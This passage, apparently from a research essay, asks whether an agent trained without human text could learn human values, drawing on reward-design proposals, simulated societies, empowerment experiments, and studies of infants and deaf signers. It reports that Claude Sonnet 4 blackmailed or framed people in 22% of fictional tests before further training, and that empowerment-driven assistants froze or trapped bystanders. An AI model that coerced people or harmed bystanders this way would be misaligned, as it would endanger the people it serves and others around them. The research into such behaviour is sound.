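The same reader suggested that reinforcement learning might give an agent desires and aversions like those people have, without any cold calculation about reward. Byrnes answered that it makes no difference whether an agent is callous because it has calculated or because callousness seems right to it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the agent's desires must be callous.

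The reader then argued that people's attachment to the outside world comes from evolution and culture, and that most human learning is imitation. An agent's own trial and error could therefore never make it care about the world. It would have to inherit caring from the way it was built or from whoever it copied. Byrnes disagreed about imitation. He thinks people imitate because they want to, and that human caring comes from reinforcement learning with an unusual reward function. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because on either view the designers have to supply a source of caring, and rewards for exam results or profits would not be enough.

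Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if an agent started out kind. After much reflection, the agent might conclude that what matters is happy flesh-and-blood people, or that any mind matters, including one that runs on a computer. Its upbringing would have rewarded both conclusions equally, since it had never met a case where they differed. Byrnes thought human social drives might respond even to a mind on a computer, because believing that a program is suffering can feel bad. He said he hadn't decided how hard this problem was, and that his post was about the cruder danger of an AI that plots against its makers.

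### Rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking

Byrnes is trying to find out what would make an agent care. He believes the human brain learns by a form of reinforcement learning, and most people care about others to some extent, so at least one reward function must produce caring. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he calls human social instincts an apparent existence proof.

Almost all reward functions in use score what an agent does or what happens in the world. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" and believes they would all make a human-like AI dangerously misaligned. He puts his hopes in rewards that also depend on the agent's thoughts. An example from the discussion of his earlier post shows the difference. Two buttons each make a rabbit disappear, one painlessly and one painfully, and then wipe the memory of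 whoever pressed them. The person will feel the same afterwards either way, but most people would still avoid the painful button because the thought of pressing it is unpleasant now.

Byrnes's picture of how the brain does this has a large part that learns and a small part that is fixed at birth:

1. The learning part builds up a model of the world and uses it to come up with thoughts and plans.
2. The fixed part, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies rewards for such things as eating when hungry, and penalties for pain.
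3. A set of predictors learns to guess, from each new thought, how the fixed part will respond.
4. The fixed part can read those guesses. It doesn't understand the thought, but the guesses tell it something about what the thought concerns, and it can make the thought pleasant or unpleasant accordingly.

Suppose an agent has burned its hand, and its pain predictor now responds to any thought of burned hands. A fixed rule could use that response to make the thought of someone else's burned hand unpleasant too. The rule would also have to distinguish someone else's hand from the agent's own, and specify whether it matters that the hand belongs to an enemy or to a character in a film.

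The details of such drives are likely to be complicated. For example, Byrnes proposes a drive to feel liked or admired, and a reader asked why people don't form circles and admire each other all day. Byrnes answered that friends do this to some extent, but admiration counts for most when it comes from someone the recipient sees as important, and it wears off when people start to take it for granted. One way to show admiration is to go along with what the other person wants, and two people who want different things can't both do that.

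The fixed part is also crude. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes mentions evidence that people are born with a face detector in the brainstem that actually detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A social drive built on a detector like that could attach to anything with that pattern. Byrnes also gives examples of human affection going astray, such as people who shut others out because compassion exhausts them and people who give more and more of their attention to imaginary friends or teddy bears. A text-free agent raised mostly among other AI agents could come to care about them and feel nothing for people.

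The work has not yet produced a reward function that anyone could test. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, also from December 2025, Byrnes says he has some hypotheses from years of work on the neuroscience, but they need checking against maps of the brain's wiring and other experiments. He says there is "no good solution" on the AI side. If someone finds one, programmers would have an advantage over evolution, because they could set the desire for status low and compassion high.

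### Cannell's simulated societies

Jacob Cannell proposed a more direct route in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and empowerment is roughly the ability to bring about many different futures. A "simbox" is a simulated world sealed off from human knowledge. Cannell thinks any agent that grows up in a society will learn what others value, because it has to predict what they want in order to get by. The agent then needs a connection between its estimate of what others want and its own motives.

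Cannell's agent would develop in four stages:

1. It starts out selfish, with rewards for curiosity and for gaining power over its surroundings, because it needs some reason to learn.
2. It learns to predict the other agents around it, including what they are trying to achieve.
3. The designers' software finds the part of its network that represents how well others are doing, and connects this to the agent's own goals.
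4. The weight on its own power falls as the weight on others rises, until it is altruistic by the time it is grown up.

A simple way to write down what it is trying to maximise would be

U = (1 − a) × own power + a × Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is its estimate of how well agent i is doing, wᵢ is how much agent i counts, and a climbs from 0 to 1 as the agent matures.

The third stage is the hardest, because nobody can say in advance where in a network the idea "she is unhappy" will form. Cannell believes that evolution solved this with what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. A crude inborn circuit responds to rough signs of something, and the brain links it to whichever learned circuit tends to be active at the same time. The link forms early, and the inborn circuit then benefits as the learned one improves. As a shortcut, designers could raise one generation of agents, inspect their networks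 to find the circuit that represents others' wishes, and give the next generation a trimmed copy as its crude inborn circuit.

The wrong learned circuit may match the crude detector best. If the detector responds to crying, the learned idea "someone is crying" will match it more closely than "someone is unhappy". An agent wired to dislike crying could then shut the door to avoid hearing it, without helping the person. Cannell acknowledges that a correct match depends on a normal early life, and gives the example of imprinting, where a newly hatched gosling that sees a person instead of a goose may follow the person around.

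Cannell and Byrnes agree on much of this, including the need for something like proxy matching. They disagree about how much has to be copied from people. Byrnes expects about thirty separate social reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about five. Cannell replied that working out and testing these mechanisms would be a large part of the research.

### Testing altruism in a sealed world

Cannell wants to raise his agents in worlds with magic instead of technology, so that they don't suspect they are in a simulation. They would have no access to the internet or modern science. Human judges would score how each agent treated the others, but the agents would never see the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. This avoids the main weakness of training on approval, but it means people can use the scores only to choose between agent designs.

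In the last test, an agent that has won supreme power in its world can either sacrifice its life to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or keep its own power to their detriment. The designers could also copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

Religion could distort the results, because an agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to behave well, just as an agent that knows about the scores does. Cannell therefore suggests designing worlds where the agents' beliefs include no such judgement, or one based on rules that have little to do with kindness.

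The agents' worlds would still depend on text, even though the agents themselves would be close to text-free. Human writers would design these worlds with help from language models, and software would generate the scenery and minor characters from text. Most of the beings an agent learned to care about would not be human. *Blog post review* (2022), a mostly sympathetic critique, raises the concern that a small village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but seeing how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger society, which might need too much computing power. The reviewer also points out that evolution may have taken half a billion years to find the inborn nudges that make people altruistic. Cannell replied that training large groups of agents together is efficient anyway, because they can share most of their networks.

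Cannell would often have the agent give people power instead of what they want, since having more options makes nearly any long-term wish easier to fulfil. Byrnes objects that people want power so that they can give it up for other things. A couple who have a child lose a lot of freedom, and an agent that valued only their freedom would count that as a loss. It might try to change them so that they no longer wanted children. Cannell answered that the agent should learn people's short-term wishes directly and use power only as a stand-in for their long-term wishes. He also suggested having the agent maximise people's power as of a fixed date, after which they could use it as they liked. Byrnes agreed that a fixed date would remove this problem. The scheme is still a design, and Cannell reports no experiment with it.

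### Rewarding an agent for someone else's options

Other researchers have tried parts of the idea on a small scale. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for the number of options open to another agent, the leader. The helper never learned what the leader wanted. One of their measures was the entropy of where the leader might be n steps later:

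C = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

where P(s) is the probability that the leader ends up in situation s. On open floor, a leader that is equally likely to move in any of four directions or stay put has 2.3 bits of choice one step ahead. At the end of a corridor, where it can only stay or go back, it has 1 bit.

In one test, the leader's apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future stood on the switch and let the leader through. In another test, the leader could reach its apple without help, but the apple was at the end of a corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to preserve the leader's options, because the leader would have few in a dead end. A helper that looked further ahead did not block the leader.

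For harder games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the entropy of the leader's next move. In a foraging game where two agents had to approach an apple together, the helper did about as well as one rewarded directly for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers and did better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. The researchers suspect this was because the leader's options change at every step, while it gets caught only occasionally.

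The researchers calculated these helpers' reward from the leader's actual policy, which an agent living among people would not have access to. The simpler measure would also be risky with people, because a helper could raise its reward by keeping someone undecided. A person who can't decide between five directions scores 2.3 bits, while one who is 96% sure where she is going scores about 0.3.

### Who gets left out

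A helper that cares about one person may make things worse for everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put an assistant, a user and a bystander in small grid worlds with movable boxes. They measured empowerment as

E = I(actions; situation three steps later)

which is how much a person's own actions tell you about where things will end up. If four equally likely actions lead to four different situations, E is 2 bits. If the assistant has arranged the boxes so that all four lead to the same situation, E is 0. This is better than counting possible destinations, since being carried off at random adds destinations without giving anyone control.

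The researchers rewarded some assistants for the user's empowerment and others for helping with the goal they inferred the user had. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
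| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant that calculates the user's options assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and has less to gain from stopping them.

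More power therefore didn't always make the assistant more harmful, and the choice of reward mattered most when the assistant had the most power. These experimental results give some support to Byrnes's view that reward design deserves more attention. They also support the worry that a machine in an assistance game would have no reason to spare a neighbour's wall.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues used a reward that added the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. The users and bystanders were all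 simple path-planning programs that did not learn to avoid the assistant or object to it.

Equal weights are a moral choice, and the researchers say there is no correct answer to check them against. The weights wᵢ in Cannell's scheme pose the same problem on a larger scale. A parent gives her own child more weight than a stranger's, and an agent that copied her weights would need to know which child to treat as its own.

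## How much of a language model's value knowledge these channels could supply

An agent with well-designed social drives would still treat people badly if it didn't know what they wanted. Demonstrations, verdicts, shared games and video contain far less information about values than a language model's training text does, and they cover some kinds of value knowledge much better than others.

### Bits and words

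The Playhouse raters supplied the largest set of verdicts in any of these experiments, with 5,104,000 good or bad marks covering about 30,400 hours of play. Those marks can carry at most 5.1 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Their timing adds at most about 8 bits per mark, which brings the total to about 6 megabytes. The real figure must be lower, because some episodes had more than one rater, and two people watching the same episode would often mark the same moments. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an average of 1.2 raters per episode.

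The Playroom setters' 320,144 distinct instructions averaged 7.5 words each, for a total of 2.4 million words, about as many as in two dozen novels. Counting repeats, the setters typed about 4.6 million words. The network's vocabulary was about 550 words, so it could get at most about 9 bits from each word and about 5 megabytes from all 4.6 million.

Leading companies seldom publish how much text they used to train their newest models, but Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 11 trillion words. That is over two million times as many words as the setters typed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter. On that estimate, Llama 3's training text holds around 7 terabytes of information, about a million times as much as the Playhouse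 marks do.

Bits are only a rough guide to value knowledge, so a ratio of a million to one doesn't make the text-free agent's position hopeless. V-JEPA 2 learned from about a million hours of video. At a modest one megabit per second, that video would take up 450 terabytes, far more than Llama 3's training text, but most of it would record details such as how light falls and leaves move. The Playroom recordings contain about a billion time steps of mouse and key data, and at most of those steps the player did nothing. Much of Llama 3's text also teaches little about values. It includes a great deal of computer code and mathematics, and a model that has read 10,000 complaints about queue-jumping learns very little from the next one.

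How much a learner gains from each bit of information also depends on what it already knows, which is why 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

### Advice worked better than examples

An experiment with language models shows how much the content of training material can matter. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests. Each test gave the model a strong goal and a chance to achieve it by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took that chance 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material:

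| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice examples, the person had the dilemma and the AI only had to talk it through, so they were much less like the test than the other material was. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour.

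The quality of the reasoning mattered more than the subject. Claude had written the advice and then revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

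This is discouraging for a text-free agent, which would get examples from imitation and verdicts from approval, but no reasons from either. However, the three million tokens of advice contained almost no new information from people, because Claude wrote them using the constitution and what it had already learned from text. The advice probably worked because the model's training text already contained many thousands of examples of blackmail, loyalty and betrayal. An agent with no concept of blackmail couldn't use an explanation of why it is wrong.

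The experiment also measured conduct rather than knowledge. A model that blackmails an engineer in a test may well know that people object to blackmail, so a fall from 22% to 1% doesn't show that it learned anything about what people value. Kutasov and colleagues did find that models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers, perhaps because pretraining had accustomed them to learning facts from documents. An agent that had learned from conversation might instead learn better from questions and answers.

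The advice that changed how a model behaves in moral dilemmas comes to about 2.3 million words, nearly the same as the distinct Playroom instructions that taught an agent to fetch toys.

### What each channel can reach

The next table covers the five kinds of value knowledge. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has tested an agent trained without human text on anything like the surveys of norms given to language models.

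| Kind of value knowledge | Channels that reach it | Reason | How much they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone wants in a visible task | Imitation, approval, shared play | The goal shows in what people do, and they correct wrong guesses quickly | Most of it, and some that text lacks |
| How people weigh their own gain against others' | Inference from behaviour, and imitation if people's interests conflict | Costly choices reveal the trade-off, given some assumptions about people's mistakes | A good part, in situations like those the agent has seen |
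| Everyday conventions | Watching, traces, imitation, approval | Many people follow them in plain sight | Most public conventions, few private ones |
| Abstract and institutional concepts | Conversation, and approval to a small extent | The agreement that makes the difference usually consists of words | Little without words |
| Reasons, and verdicts on rare cases | Approval of imagined cases for verdicts, conversation for reasons | A judge can rule only on a case that the agent can show | Some verdicts, hardly any reasons |

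Text is a poor source of the first kind of knowledge, as Gemini's results in SIMA 2's training games suggest, although some of those failures came from poor steering rather than poor understanding. An agent that had worked beside people for a year might be better than a language model at recognizing that a man with his arms full wants the cupboard opened.

The two are harder to compare on generosity. Books are full of generous and selfish people, so a language model may predict fairly well how much of a windfall someone would give away. In the onion game, an agent learned only one narrow trade-off. An agent could learn many more from a simulated town where people had to share tools, space and time, if the agent's designers supplied the necessary assumptions about people.

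A text-free agent would probably do best on the conventions that language models are weak on, such as those about reading in church or those that differ between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. But it would see only the conventions people follow in front of cameras. Conventions also cover how to break off an engagement and what to say to a colleague whose father has died, and a silent recording of either conversation would show only two people talking.

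An agent without language could still learn something about institutional concepts. It could learn a good deal about ownership, for example, by seeing that people carry the same coat home every day and protest when a stranger puts it on. Promises are harder to learn because they depend on what people said. Suppose a man tells his neighbour on Monday that he will lend her his ladder on Thursday, and she is annoyed when he forgets. An agent that watched many such cases might learn that people sometimes get annoyed when someone doesn't do something, but it couldn't predict when without knowing what was said earlier.

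An agent can ask for a verdict on a rare case by acting it out in a simulation, as with the imagined episodes in ReQueST. This works for a runaway train because the difficult part of the case is where the train and the people are. It wouldn't work for deciding whether to publish a dead poet's letters against her wishes, because the letters, the wishes and the publication all consist of words.

### Infants and helpers

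Infants are the nearest natural comparison for an agent that learns without text, because they learn about people for a year or so before they say much. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants under a year old who watched a character try to climb a hill preferred a second character who helped it over a third who got in its way. If the finding is right, infants have some ability to judge how people treat each other before they can speak.

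Other laboratories got mixed results when they repeated the experiment. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025) reports a much larger attempt, in which 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old. Of the 567 infants with usable results, 49% preferred the helper, about what chance would produce.

This is strong evidence against a preference that any laboratory can easily detect, but it doesn't settle whether infants have one. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that all 37 laboratories used the same method. The preference might not exist, the method might not detect it, or the pandemic might have affected the infants or the testing. They add that testing more infants makes the average more certain but doesn't make any one infant's response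 more reliable. It is also unclear whether an infant who looks longer at a character likes it, finds it surprising or is confused.

Hamlin has since found the preference again with a different scene and older infants. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), 11-month-olds watched puppet shows online in which a puppet lost its ball and other puppets either gave it back or took it away. The infants looked more at the puppets that always helped. When a puppet behaved out of character in one of five shows, the results were mixed. If the uncharacteristic act came first, the infants showed no preference.

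Woo and colleagues also cite combined analyses that find an overall preference for helpers even after including failed replications. These analyses can reproduce biases from the small studies they include, so the large replication deserves more weight for infants under about ten months, though it provides less evidence about 11-month-olds. Either way, infants seem to have trouble judging anyone who is mostly kind, and an agent would have to judge such people all the time.

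Other studies suggest an early sense of fairness. *Infants Consider the Distributor's Intentions in Resource Allocation* concludes that infants who can't yet speak consider what someone was trying to do when sharing things out. The experience with research on helpers is a reason to wait for larger studies before relying on these findings.

Even a solid result in infants would be hard to apply to machines. Infants who don't speak have still heard speech every day. Their brains also evolved among other people, and a preference for helpers might be partly inborn. An artificial network has neither advantage. A reliable preference in infants would show that such judgements don't require speaking, but it wouldn't show that a network could learn them from video.

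### Deaf people with late access to language

Between 90% and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and few of those parents become fluent in one. Many of these children grow up watching people closely and learn their first full language years later than other children do, so they offer better evidence than infants about what someone can learn by watching.

Most of the research concerns false beliefs. In the standard test, a girl puts something in a box, and someone moves it while she is away. Children have to predict where she will look. They usually pass at about four, when they understand that she will act on what she believes, even if it is false.

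*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews several decades of this work. In one study, deaf children who had learned to sign late passed an average of 1.44 out of three false-belief tests, although their average age was over nine. Deaf children with a signing relative at home passed an average of 2.73, slightly more than hearing preschoolers. The two deaf groups had similar non-verbal intelligence, and teachers rated their language skills about equally. The groups differed in how early they had been able to talk with their families about things that weren't in front of them, such as other people's thoughts.

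In a study of 22 Nicaraguan signers, 10 of the 11 who had learned to sign before age ten passed a false-belief test, compared with 4 of the 11 who had learned after twelve. When retelling a silent cartoon, the late learners described various mental states but often left out ignorance and deception. An agent would need to understand ignorance and deception to know that people object to lies.

In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested people with even less access to language. Four deaf Nicaraguan adults, aged 26 to 35, had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their families through their own gestures. The researchers compared them with six deaf signers and with hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling.

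All four knew what a person opposite them could see on the other side of a card. They also did as well as the other groups at working out how an object looked from that person's position. The false-belief tests used as few words as possible:

1. The participant chose between plates of one, two and four biscuits, picked the four, and found that they were fake.
2. A newcomer who hadn't seen this came in, and the participant predicted which plate the newcomer would choose. A correct prediction earned a small sum of money.
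3. A second test worked the same way with a matchbox that contained a key. Participants predicted whether the newcomer would match it with something to light or with a lock.

None of the four passed either test. They predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real biscuits and match the matchbox with the lock, as if the newcomer knew what they knew. Half of the signers and half of the Spanish speakers passed the biscuit test, and fewer passed the matchbox test.

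Four people is a tiny group. Even if half of all adults in their position could pass the biscuit test, four chosen at random would all fail it about 6% of the time. The hearing group's poor results also suggest that schooling, or familiarity with odd puzzles, helps. But some of the Spanish speakers, who had about as little schooling as the four, passed both tests.

Evidence from tests with few or no words suggests that people with little language have trouble reasoning about beliefs, and not just with the tests. Meristo and Surian describe an experiment that tracked the eye movements of children around the age of two. Deaf children with hearing parents did as well as hearing children when a character's belief was true, but worse when it was false. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* argues from similar results that children need language to develop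 this reasoning as well as to understand the questions. According to *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, a brain region that responds to stories about people's thoughts was less specialised in 12 children who had learned sign language up to seven years late. Its responses resembled those of younger children with about as many years of language.

However, *False belief understanding in deaf children* cites experiments in which the eye movements of infants between 6 and 24 months old suggested that they expected people to act on false beliefs. Researchers disagree about what those eye movements mean. Late signers also keep getting better at understanding false beliefs, so learning to sign late doesn't permanently prevent that understanding.

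People who can't keep track of false beliefs will misjudge many everyday moral situations. To them, a man who takes someone else's umbrella by mistake looks like a thief, and consent obtained by a lie looks like any other consent. But the four Nicaraguan adults got on with their families and neighbours, sought out company and showed no signs of social impairment, so they must have known a great deal about what people want and how to behave. This fits the order in which children start to talk about minds. *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study* reports that children, including deaf children who sign, talk about wanting and liking well before they talk about thinking and knowing.

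The evidence from humans doesn't set a limit on what machines can learn. A person has no strong reason to work out what a stranger believes about a matchbox, but designers could train an agent on millions of episodes in which its reward depended on working out what others believe, such as games where a partner looks for a tool that someone has moved. Such an agent might learn to track false beliefs without language. The human cases show that decades of watching people may not be enough to learn this, even for a brain that evolved to understand other people, so designers who want their agent to understand deception should train it on deception deliberately.

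### Whether values live mainly in language

These cases bear on a wider disagreement about what human values consist of. On one view, most of them are linguistic and cultural concepts. Hunger and pain are inborn, but they settle few of the choices facing someone who is warm and fed. For the rest, people rely on ideas about what they ought to do, which they learn from parents, neighbours and books. This would explain why a conversation can change someone's values and why political opinions with no logical connection often come as a set. People hear these opinions together, so approval of one spreads to the others.

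If this view is right, language models learned so much about human values because they trained on the language that values consist of. An agent trained without human text would miss most of it. It might learn that people avoid pain and like company, but learn hardly anything about dignity or loyalty to a cause.

The opposing view is that values rest on feeling and perception, and that words come later as labels. People who are warm and fed still want their friends' respect, and this wish appears to be as inborn as hunger. Some people find it hard to put their values into words. When a word has two meanings, people may value only one of them, so what they value can't be the word itself. Defenders of the linguistic view can accept this last point and say that "linguistic" refers to abstract concepts that language shapes and passes on, whether or not anyone is speaking.

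If values rest on perception, a text-free learner should arrive at similar concepts, because categories like "hurt", "sharing" and "friend" help anyone predict what people will do next. Vision models trained without captions lend this some support, since they predicted people's feelings about photographs, though they needed people's ratings first. The evidence from the four Nicaraguan adults supports the view for ordinary social life but counts against it for beliefs.

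Each view seems right about some of the five items. People's actions show what they want in a task, how generous they are and how they behave in a queue, and many of these habits may predate any description of them. Consent and copyright are different, because changing the words that define them changes what they are. The ruling on American airspace changed nothing about the land or the sky, so an agent could not have discovered it by observing them.

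Learning from text may also have a drawback. The values people write down are partly the ones that spread well, which aren't always the ones they live by. For example, people write more about courage than about punctuality, but they may care more about punctuality when they are waiting for someone. An agent that learned from behaviour would get a less flattering but in some ways more accurate picture of people.

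### What conversation alone would recover

Talking to people would give an agent trained without human text access to promises, excuses and reasons. By Shannon's estimate, a ten-word reply carries roughly 50 bits of information, compared with at most one for a yes-or-no verdict. The agent could also ask about whatever it didn't understand, which a model reading a fixed collection of text can't do.

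An hour of talk contains 9,000 words at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. The childhood figure in this table assumes a child hears three hours of talk a day until age ten.

| Amount of language | Words | Hours of talk |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the advice that improved Claude's behaviour | 2.3 million | 250 |
| A childhood up to the age of ten | 100 million | 11,000 |
| As much as Llama 3's training text | 11 trillion | 1.2 billion |

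The amount in the last row is too large to collect by ordinary means. If Ineffable Intelligence spent all of its $1.1 billion paying people $20 an hour to talk, it would get about 4% of that amount. The amount in the first row would be cheap to collect, but it would help only an agent that already understood most of what people were telling it.

The childhood figure is the most interesting, because a ten-year-old knows a great deal about promises, fairness and excuses. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* similarly compares the length of its Playroom recordings to the time a child takes to become fluent in speech. The recordings cover 9,300 hours of play, close to the 11,000 hours in the table, but contain less than a twentieth as many words because the players were mostly moving about. At $20 an hour, 11,000 hours of talk would cost $220,000.

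A machine might need far more talk than a child, because children hear words while being fed, comforted and told off, and they have an inborn interest in people. An agent in a simulated world could have some of the same context, and it could practise between conversations without using anyone's time. None of the experiments with simulated worlds comes close to testing whether this would be enough, so 11,000 hours is better read as a lower estimate than a forecast.

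The topics an agent heard people discuss would matter as much as the amount of talk it heard. Gagne and Coppola cite research on the first generation of Nicaraguan signers, whose young language had few words for knowing and believing. The signers' understanding of false beliefs improved over two years as they met more of these words, though not on every test. An agent that heard 11,000 hours of talk about toys and tables would learn mostly about those objects. To learn human values, it would need to hear people argue about who knew what, complain about friends who let them down, and explain why they forgave them.

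Conversation would still leave gaps. People rarely discuss what everyone around them takes for granted, and they may not raise shameful or private matters with a machine. Few people could explain maritime law or how a court treats a forged will, and an agent that learned those subjects from specialists' lectures would in effect be learning from human text read aloud. Rare cases on which people disagree would come up only if the agent thought to ask about them.

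Once the agent could hold a conversation, it could easily get many hours of conversation. A million users each talking to it for ten minutes a day would provide a childhood's worth of language in under two hours, and as much as Llama 3's text in about 20 years. By then it would effectively have a corpus of human language. The choice of speakers would matter long before that. Ten thousand hours with one person would mostly teach the agent that person's opinions. It would learn more about where people differ, which is what language models predict worst, from an hour each with 10,000 people, including some in Algeria and Saudi Arabia.
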